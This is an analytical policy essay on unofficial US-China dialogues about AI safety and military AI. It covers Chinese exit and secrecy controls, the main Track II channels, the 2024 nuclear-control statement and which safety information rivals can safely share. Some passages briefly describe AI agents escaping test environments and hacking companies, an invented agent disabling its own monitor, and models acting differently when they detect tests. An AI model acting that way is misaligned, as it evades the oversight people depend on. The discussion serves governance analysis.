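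Congress may want to go further. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026) reports that members of both parties asked Trump to bar Americans from supporting Chinese civilian intelligence agencies. If "supporting" were defined broadly, the ban might cover a conference held jointly with the institute that employs Liu Chong, who took part in the 2024 nuclear talks. The institute is widely believed to answer to China's Ministry of State Security.

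### What Beijing allows

Chinese AI researchers increasingly need permission to leave the country. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop people whose departure might endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The rules can apply to engineers, company founders and specialists, Prior writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026).

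Bloomberg found that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed approval to travel abroad since the start of the year, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By late September, some executives' spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips. Officials had grown more worried about losing technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the purchase.

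*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) points out that China's exit controls on AI talent require approval for travel but do not ban it completely. China already applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state companies, and has now extended them to the private companies that build frontier models.

Permission to attend also gives the other side information. If a DeepSeek engineer appears at a meeting in Singapore, the Americans can infer that some office in Beijing approved the trip. This gives the engineer's remarks more weight and makes it harder for Beijing to disown them. Last-minute withdrawals are harder to interpret, because an official may have objected to the meeting or just not processed the form in time.

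A meeting held in China avoids the exit rules but is subject to others. A foreign non-profit without an office there generally needs a Chinese partner institution, which has to register the event with the police. That partner therefore shares responsibility for whatever the guests say.

Secrecy law also limits what Chinese participants can discuss. A revision of the state-secrets law that took effect in May 2024 extended protection to "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if disclosed. People whose jobs give them access to secrets need approval to travel, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave those jobs. Since July 2023, the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", even when they are not secret. Neither phrase has clear limits, so an engineer who describes how a Chinese model failed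 a safety test cannot be sure that this is legal, and has good reason to discuss only what the company has published.

American participants also need to know whom their Chinese counterparts can reach. Guest and his co-authors expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than Americans do. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer that receives public money. The first months of the talks in Norway had a similar imbalance, with scholars on one side and people closer to power on the other.

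But close ties to one part of the Chinese state may be of little use with another. A professor who advises the science ministry, for example, may not know what military leaders think. Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI, including the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military, and finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating its risks. The military is a particular problem because it belongs to the Communist Party, not the government. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argues that this limits the Foreign Ministry's authority to speak for the military.

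### Whom company scientists represent

Asia Society calls frontier AI the first technology of such importance to be developed by private companies rather than governments. Many of the people who understand it best therefore work for those companies. The US government office with the most experience testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot stop them from releasing a model.

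A scientist from Anthropic or Alibaba can explain how a model behaves and may be able to change how the company tests the next one, but cannot promise that competitors will follow or that either government will approve. The company might also have a commercial reason to favour a particular safety rule, such as one that it already meets and its rivals would find expensive. A sincere employee might not notice this bias.

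A go-between's employer can also discredit them at home. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the testing centre four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. A current Anthropic employee who returns from a meeting with Chinese scientists may likewise struggle to get officials in Washington to listen.

One objection to these dialogues is that the company scientists who take part are unelected and work for the firms that own the AI systems under discussion. The physicists at Pugwash were also unelected, but their employers did not own the missiles. The objection is strongest when company scientists start deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the people who would bear that risk are absent. It is much weaker when they explain how a model failed or why a test is unreliable. Organisers could ask them for that kind of evidence and leave decisions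 about acceptable risk to governments, which must at least answer for those decisions.

It also helps to agree at the start whether each participant speaks for a company or only for themselves. Guest and his co-authors advise organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise, when a lab does something its scientist argued against, the other side may conclude that the scientist was lying.

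### The case against meeting

Critics in Washington worry first that these dialogues could leak technical know-how. Guest and his co-authors support the dialogues but accept that participants could reveal ideas for building more powerful models, which would speed up the AI race and give more people access to dangerous systems. They suggest banning the sharing of technical specifics, choosing participants carefully, and focusing on conceptual questions.

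Those precautions would probably stop most accidental leaks in a formal session, but over dinner they depend much more on individual judgement. They also make the talks less useful, because the engineers who could explain the most tend to know the most sensitive information. An organiser who cannot prove that nothing leaked may face accusations, as the American weapons laboratories did in the 1990s.

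A second objection is that Beijing uses talk of dialogue to improve its image. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, disclosed in the 2022 CSIS article that the US military had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of military AI and had been refused both times. In the same period, a Chinese colonel called in the New York Times for rules on AI, and other Chinese figures published similar appeals. Allen argued that China was getting praise for wanting talks without holding any. The two presidents have since discussed military AI, but talks between scholars still cannot replace the talks between military officers that Allen wanted.

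Organisers can make propaganda harder by taking money from non-partisan sources and inviting people from other countries. Former officials reply that the United States also learns from the talks. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Without it, she asked, how would they understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"?

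That argument may persuade a sceptical senator. It would also persuade a Chinese security official to keep the country's best engineers at home.

The hardest objection to answer is that the talks may give false reassurance. Experts from both countries can sincerely agree that a risk is serious while their countries' companies and armed forces carry on as before. Officials who read a friendly summary of the talks may then relax. Chinese nuclear experts gave their American colleagues reassurances about the size of China's arsenal that they may have believed but that later looked wrong.

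Guest and his co-authors favour publishing a summary when participants agree to one. If each country knows that the other's experts are worried, it is harder for either to skip precautions on the assumption that its rival will. This is a fair point, but it concerns what experts believe rather than what anyone has done. A more honest summary would also name the companies or agencies that have adopted each measure, and would say so when none has.

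## Unofficial US-China channels on AI and their results

The main unofficial US-China dialogues on AI have mostly produced glossaries, draft rules and joint statements. None seems to have published a list of companies or agencies that adopted its recommendations. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, but many have left little public record. Five efforts have left a fuller one.

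| Channel | When and where | Who takes part | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | About twice a year since 2019, in third countries | Security and technology experts, with some official observers | Glossary entries and joint papers |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Two years of talks, in person and online | Academics and former officials from the US, China, Europe and Latin America | Draft code of conduct on military AI |
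| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, 2023 to 2026 | Senior scientists and governance experts | A statement after each meeting |
| Shaikh Group | Geneva, July and October 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, and experts from Chinese state-backed institutions | None |
| Singapore's scientific exchange | Singapore, April 2025 and May 2026 | Researchers, companies and government safety institutes | Two reports on research priorities |

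### Brookings and Tsinghua

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) describes the rules from the Chinese side. The two institutions choose the venue, subjects and participants together. They have invited officials to observe and have sent summary reports to government departments. Both call the dialogue Track II, although the official observers make it look more like Track 1.5. The Tsinghua centre also does research for the Chinese foreign and science ministries, so its reports probably reach officials, but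 it also has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

There are few public cases of AI weapons going wrong, so the teams invented scenarios involving autonomous weapons, automated systems in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders in battle. At the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they also discussed the first six terms for a public glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared what each government had already published rather than writing shared definitions. Xiao and Zhu report "consensus" on 25 terms, which may mean only that both teams accepted the comparisons. The teams still disagreed about where autonomy ends and intelligence begins.

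A later joint paper shows what the delegates can say in public. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggests three ways to decide which dangers to tackle first:

- multiply the probability of each event by the harm it would do;
- count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis;
- start with the systems closest to military use.

Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun Chenghao, replying from the Chinese side, prefers to start with the systems closest to use while watching for sudden advances in immature ones.

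Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that compliance with almost any AI treaty would be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot easily tell military AI software from civilian software, or a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Checking would take so much access that it would look like spying. Kahl therefore favours steps that each side could take without inspecting the other, such as giving notice of exercises with drone swarms and promising not to fake messages on crisis lines.

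Neither government has announced adopting any of this. Ryan Hass, who helps lead the American side, said on the Brookings podcast that progress had been "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the result that can most plausibly be credited to the dialogue.

### A draft code and an imaginary dead pilot

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is a private mediation organisation in Geneva that mostly works on armed conflicts. Its talks on military AI brought together people with backgrounds in diplomacy, intelligence, law and weapons design. The centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* explains that the talks aimed to "break away from public positions" and look for common limits before these weapons became too widespread to restrict. The page names no funder.

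According to the Centre's announcement, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make AI-enabled military systems safer. They did not promise that anyone would adopt the restrictions, and there is no public sign that either government has.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a similar effort around 2020. He recalls in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that the participants were then drafting definitions and a voluntary code for autonomous weapons. This sounds like the Centre's process, but the article does not name the organiser. The two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions. For instance, the Chinese might say "platform" where Americans said "system".

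The group's most useful exercise was a role-play between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The players representing the country that owned the weapon could not convince the others that it had fired unintentionally. A former American official who took part said this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. The participants then moved on to standards for testing weapons before use and for investigating accidents.

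Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so the draft standards cover how each would investigate an accident involving its own weapon and keep that weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it. The standards would help only if the evidence convinced outsiders, because otherwise the injured country would still be relying on the word of the country that fired.

The talks were sometimes unfriendly. The former official remembered a Chinese participant proposing a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, asking (perhaps as a joke) whether the result would be one dead American.

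In May 2024 the group met in Thailand at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. The American team had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards. One participant claimed that without Track II, AI "probably" would not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023, because officials had to be comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. The claim is plausible but hard to accept in full, because ChatGPT had already drawn worldwide attention to AI, and China had joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in signing a declaration on AI safety in Britain that same month.

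### The Shaikh Group's Geneva meetings

The security experts could discuss weapons, but they did not build the most capable AI models. In 2023 the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, tried to reach some of the people who built those models.

A group founded by Salman Shaikh held two meetings in Geneva, in July and October. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. They discussed the risks of more capable systems, investment in safety research, and possible technical cooperation. Shaikh said he had seen "an opportunity to bring together key US and Chinese actors working on AI".

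ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest AI developers, did not take part in the talks. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend either, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024). American companies could therefore explain how they tested their models, but nobody from the big Chinese companies was there to respond. A Tsinghua professor might know how a Chinese lab worked but had no power to change its practices.

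The meetings were kept from the public, but the governments knew about them. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, a negotiator who attended told the Financial Times that the organisers had informed the White House and officials in Britain and China before going ahead. Firstpost describes this as "support from the White House". The weaker account is safer, because officials often let a private meeting go ahead without endorsing it.

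The Financial Times revealed the meetings on 11 January 2024, citing several people with direct knowledge of them. Shaikh spoke on the record. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. China's embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance, but it neither confirmed the meetings nor distanced itself from them.

One participant said the world could not set safety standards without this group of actors, and that "if they agree, it makes it much easier to bring the others along". Reports link the talks to a UN Security Council meeting about AI in July 2023 and to the British summit in November, but they disagree about which influenced the other. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, writes that the talks affected those discussions. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China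 AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the participants exchanged views on proposals raised in them. The Security Council met on 18 July, so the first Geneva meeting would have had little time to influence it. The October meeting could have helped to prepare some of the people who went to Britain, but nobody has published a proposal that started in Geneva and ended up in the summit's declaration.

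Exposure of the Geneva talks seems to have done little damage. Some American coverage called them "covert" and stressed Tsinghua's links to the Communist Party. But Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024) reports that by the end of the month Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, had said the United States was willing to cooperate with China on AI. Official talks began in May. The secret Taliban talks of 2011 had broken down after a leak because an excluded ally feared the outcome, whereas nobody stood to lose much from the Geneva meetings, and the governments most concerned already knew about them.

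A negotiator said the group planned to meet again to work on technical proposals for making AI systems follow each society's laws and norms. There seems to be no public account of a third meeting. The Shaikh Group may have continued its work with less publicity, or the official dialogue may have made that work seem less necessary.

### Scientists who sign statements

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety meet privately and then publish what they agree on under their own names. The scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings with various hosts. The third took place at the Berggruen Institute's house in Venice, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

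The participants' demands have changed as AI has improved. In its first statement, IDAIS (2023) asked governments to require developers to register advanced models, submit to outside audits and have procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that developers should not cross, and in Venice that September they called AI safety a "global public good". The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people using them. Fu Ying attended that meeting too, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

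The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, focused more on criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the meeting's statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of capability that would trigger tests and, if necessary, a delay before release. They wanted these set out in a legal agreement rather than a voluntary promise. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

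A month later Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue, and Bessent described its purpose as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. That purpose closely matches what was discussed in London, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, ten days before the meeting, probably prompted both. Officials in Washington and Beijing could work out the danger for themselves.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), says that joint statements of this kind "informed" later official negotiations. That could mean anything from diplomats borrowing some of the text to their only having heard of the meeting.

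The signatories' standing is the main strength of these statements. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and a Chinese official who distrusts American companies may still listen to Yao. But eminent scientists do not necessarily speak for the engineers who build the models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that Chinese frontier labs generally regarded safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. It also judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in China and that cooperation against misuse had better prospects. An American who read only the joint statements would overestimate how worried Chinese companies are.

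### Singapore's consensus on research

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. It avoided the hardest disagreements by leaving out the question of what governments should forbid. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

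The exchange met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, a few days after the Beijing summit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents over the past year had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report draws on the practice of leading developers and sets out ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. The principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

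More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all as individuals. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. This was an advance on Geneva, where the Chinese companies had been absent. But the list of contributors includes nobody from Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. It also includes nobody from the US government, though it does include officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and researchers from an academy under China's industry ministry.

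The contributors describe the document as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", which explains much of its success. A Huawei engineer and an Anthropic researcher can agree that someone should study how models behave when they recognise a test, without obliging either company to act. Nobody has shown that the 2025 edition changed how much any government or company spent on the subjects it recommended, which would be the obvious result to look for.

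All four founders of the International Dialogues and Concordia AI's chief executive sit on Singapore's steering committee, and an expert from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is among the contributors. People who already know each other can get to work quickly, but when a dozen dialogues share many of the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence that Americans and Chinese see the risks alike than agreement among a dozen independent groups would be.

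### More talks in 2026

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told NPR that she had joined several "very substantive" discussions in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer. She said people spoke more freely because they did not have to reach a public consensus. Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies includes AI in a wider dialogue on economics, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) runs a dialogue on the digital economy. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue agreed on recommendations to both governments in October 2025.

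In July, Concordia AI held a safety forum in Shanghai during the conference that Asia Society's researchers attended. Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, spoke at the forum, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Xi attended the conference for the first time that month, which probably made safety an easier subject for Chinese hosts.

Shanahan told NPR that the Chinese participants saw their country as the underdog, but for the first time were saying that AI was too important to wait until China had caught up. But when American AI companies called in September for a global agreement to slow the development of frontier models, the idea "did not go over well in China".

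Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven people who had negotiated with China for the US government and six who worked on Track II or AI safety to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost everything. Thirteen people recruited largely through Kimmel's professional contacts are too few and too selective a sample to settle the matter, and the negotiators may be too pessimistic after years of failed talks. Still, people who expect dialogue to fail seldom take part in it, so hopeful participants will tend to dominate any Track II meeting. Organisers could correct for this by having a few sceptical former negotiators read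 the proposals before publication.

The experts, too, want governments in charge. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that official talks mattered because they gave Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue, told NPR that Track II could gain time and lay the groundwork but could not make up for a lack of leadership.

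### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement?

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant result of the official contacts on AI up to then. It is also the best evidence that unofficial contacts can produce results. Shanahan told NPR that the agreement was "only possible" because experts had spent years discussing the subject quietly in Track II talks.

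MacCarthy and Schonander give a much less flattering account. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control and would have done so whatever the other did. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

The order of events partly supports Shanahan. Brookings reported in the spring of 2024, before the first official AI talks, that its American and Chinese experts agreed that humans must keep control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders said nearly the same thing more than half a year later. But there are few other ways to express the idea, so the similar wording doesn't prove that the leaders borrowed it.

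MacCarthy and Schonander are clearly right about American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had published no comparable promise, but the Communist Party controls its armed forces so tightly that it probably wasn't planning to let a computer launch its missiles. Track II is therefore unlikely to have changed either country's intentions.

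It could still have changed what Beijing was willing to say. China had avoided official nuclear talks for decades and disliked being asked to copy American commitments. If Chinese experts told their government that the Americans were serious about this commitment, and American experts told theirs that Beijing might agree to it, a joint statement would have looked less risky to both governments. This sequence is plausible, and Shanahan was well placed to see part of it.

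The evidence lacks an account from anyone who negotiated the text. Shanahan had left government in 2020, whereas Sarah Beran had seen from inside the White House how Track II fed into the military talks. Official diplomacy is another possible explanation. Kimmel writes that the two governments concentrated on nuclear command and control in 2024, and the Chinese AI safety newsletter credits the official meeting in Geneva.

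On this evidence, the unofficial talks probably made the statement somewhat easier to reach, but saying it was "only possible" because of them is too strong. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because MacCarthy and Schonander explain why the governments held the policy, while Shanahan explains how they came to announce it together.

The statement is also narrower than it sounds. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends an immediate response, a president who believes the report and orders a launch has still kept human control over the decision. Sun Chenghao similarly says that, in military systems generally, a human's role is often little more than formal approval. Kahl would add a promise by both countries not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, a danger the 2024 text leaves out.

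MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless see the statement as a model for future understandings, because neither country had to trade anything for it. If they are right, experts can help in a fairly modest way, by looking for precautions that both governments already take, or would take anyway, and finding words for them that both leaders could say in public.

### Choosing a go-between

Almost all these meetings needed a host or a convener from outside the two governments. The obvious candidates have different weaknesses.

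| Candidate | Acceptable to both sides? | Technical skill | Own stake in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Yes, as a host and messenger | Strong universities, but little experience of testing frontier models for governments | Fairly small |
| Singapore | Yes, for scientific work | A government safety institute and two successful exchanges | Moderate, as a business hub that wants companies to adopt AI |
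| A Gulf state | Uncertain | Growing, especially in the United Arab Emirates | Large, because it needs American chips |
| A UN body | More to Beijing than to Washington | Good at convening, weaker on frontier models | Wants a larger role in governing AI |
| A private mediator | Yes, for discreet talks | Has to invite experts | Mostly its reputation and its donors |

Switzerland has the longest record. Geneva hosted both the Shaikh Group's meetings and the first official talks, and Swiss diplomats regularly carry messages between governments. But they would have trouble judging a disputed account of an AI failure and would need to borrow engineers from a university or a company. Almost every company with the right skills does business with the United States or China.

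Singapore comes closest to having its own information. Its officials already work with safety researchers from both countries, and it has run events with Tsinghua University, including a 2024 forum that the National University of Singapore helped to convene. But organising a research agenda is much easier than telling the US or Chinese government that its explanation of an accident is wrong. Singapore trades heavily with both countries, so either could punish it for a frank answer. It would probably do best at getting terms and methods agreed before an incident, when nobody is being blamed for one.

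A Gulf state could offer money, privacy and, in the case of Qatar and Oman, long experience mediating between the Americans and Iranians. But the Emirates want to become an AI power and depend on Washington's permission to buy the chips they need, so Beijing could reasonably question their neutrality. Washington has had doubts too, because G42, the leading Emirati AI company, used to rely on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Kydd's theory allows for a biased intermediary, but the listener has to know which side it favors, and the Emirates have reasons to please both.

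**A UN body** would suit China's stated wish to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, although Beijing is also building its own organisation. The Trump administration is much less enthusiastic about the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that it sent only working-level officials to the UN's global dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2026. In the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman added that international organisations may move even more slowly than governments, and that "intergovernmental" meetings generally leave out the companies that build the models.

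**A private mediator** can invite whomever it likes without committing any state. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports on four dialogues that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Tsinghua ran for Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. According to the report, the Centre has worked in China since 2008 and has more than 300 staff. In one of the dialogues' scenarios, a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship, and the experts noted that the countries involved had no standard way to communicate about it. They recommended inviting defence and foreign ministry officials to observe future meetings. A private mediator is well suited to talks that governments want to hear about without attending. However, it cannot protect participants from prosecution and has few means of protecting secrets from a determined intelligence service.

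The candidates could also divide the work. For instance, Singapore's scientists could write a test or a definition, and a Geneva mediator could privately ask officials in the two capitals whether they would accept it. The scientists would lose some control over how the mediator presented their work, so they would be wise to have the mediator deliver the written text too.

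## What AI safety information rivals can share

A description of a safety test can also help its reader build a stronger model, because developers often use the same methods to make models safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that it can also teach a model Communist Party ideology.

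Critics worry that talks could leak technical know-how. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) adds that talks may also reveal how powerful a country's systems already are. A rival government would value learning that an unreleased model can break into bank networks, even if it learned nothing about how to build one.

### Six kinds of information

| Information | Invented example | Value to the receiver's safety | What it could reveal or enable |
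|---|---|---|---|
| Risk concepts and red lines | No AI system may copy itself to outside computers without human approval | Modest until somebody defines the terms | Very little |
| Safety practices | Two people must agree before a model in training gets internet access | High, if the receiver adopts them | That the sender may have a model that needs them |
| Evaluation methods | A simulated network that shows whether a model tries to escape | High | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities |
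| Evaluation results | An unreleased model completed seven of the ten steps in a simulated break-in | Moderate, as a sign of what is coming | How advanced the sender is |
| Model vulnerabilities | A form of words that makes a model ignore its safeguards | High, if the receiver's model has the same weakness | A way to attack the sender's model |
| Evidence of loss of control | An AI agent switched off the software that was monitoring it | Very high | The agent's abilities and the security gap it used |

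Rivals can discuss red lines freely, and they still have to work out much of what those lines cover. Two engineers may both accept a rule against AI models copying themselves but disagree about whether it applies when a model copies itself to another of its developer's servers. They can settle that question without describing any real model.

Safety practices are nearly as safe to share, although Guest and Williams warn that a precaution is evidence of what a company's models may be able to do. If a company mentions that it has started testing its models for skill with biological weapons, listeners may conclude that the models could have that skill. A speaker can avoid this by presenting the practice as a general rule, but then outsiders cannot tell whether the company follows it.

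Evaluation methods are harder to judge, because some are fairly safe to share and others are not. Testers want to know how much harm a model could do, so they use special prompts or extra training to bring out its full abilities. Simply telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A thorough test of a model's ability to design pathogens therefore gives whoever has it a way to bring out that ability and a score to improve on.

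Guest and Williams would rather share tests of whether a model can escape human oversight. A rival would gain less from these tests because a government has little use for a weapon that nobody controls. Sharing them still carries some risk, since a model that can copy itself and keep running can also act independently in other ways, which developers of AI agents want.

The most useful subjects include some of the most sensitive. Kimmel's panel of former negotiators and AI safety specialists scored chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and biosecurity controls on models, among the highest for feasibility and value combined. The two governments could agree on which abilities to test for and what result should delay a model's release, while each wrote its own test questions and kept them secret.

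Test results for a released model give away little, because a rival can usually run the test itself. For an unreleased model, a company could limit what it shares to whether the result was above or below an agreed threshold. It is uncertain whether more openness about results would make an AI race less dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

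Timing matters most when companies share vulnerabilities. Security researchers who find a flaw in software normally give its maker time to repair it before they publish. An AI company could likewise repair its own model before telling its rivals about a flaw. If it cannot find a repair, describing the general type of weakness would be safer than sharing the exact words that exploit it.

Evidence of loss of control is probably the most valuable of the six. Kimmel writes that since May 2026 AI agents have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Another developer would want to know what task and access such an agent had, what it did, how people noticed and what stopped it. A company can share this without handing over the model or explaining how it was trained. The full computer logs, however, would reveal how skilled the agent was and which security gap it used.

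### What the two 2025 papers found

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks of joint safety research. Such research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage. Secrets could be exposed, for example, if researchers were estimating how much damage an AI cyberattack would do to a power grid, because they would need to know the grid's weak points.

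They then applied these risks to four areas of research. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on ways of verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification can be limited to confirming what one side has already claimed, and protocols mostly contain common knowledge. Cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluation methods was harder. A jointly owned computing centre could be used to train a dangerous model as easily as to run safety research, and a partner could tamper with the centre. But some infrastructure seemed fairly safe to share, such as Inspect, the British government's general-purpose software for testing AI models.

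The paper relies on structured judgement rather than measurement, and it does not assess the benefits of each area. None of its 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have worried more about inspections and less about helping a rival catch up.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for concerns that the two countries already share. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two of the researchers then rated how much the countries agreed on each subject.

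| Agreement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users, using AI to improve safety |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, testing, outside audits |
| Weak | Privacy, legal liability, disclosing information about AI systems |

The weak agreement on disclosure is a bad sign for a channel meant for sharing information. There is moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, but the tests for them have different purposes. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the test was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. A model that refused to name any poison but helped with innocent-sounding laboratory steps could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

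Much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. On the Chinese side, one draft of a 2024 safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. The ratings are therefore out of date, although the method would be easy to repeat.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments handle tests related to national security and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals, while standards bodies handle ordinary product reliability. Unofficial dialogues would take up newer questions, such as how to register powerful models and use AI to test other AI. Many of the experts would probably prefer more dramatic subjects, but they can discuss these in detail.

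### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, argues for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the two wouldn't need to agree to do the same things. They would also exchange selected lessons, such as new threats and ways of testing for them, and would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

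Sheehan expects two benefits. Safer models in either country are less likely to cause a disaster that spreads to the other. Each side would also know more about what the other is doing, so its leaders would be less likely to assume the worst.

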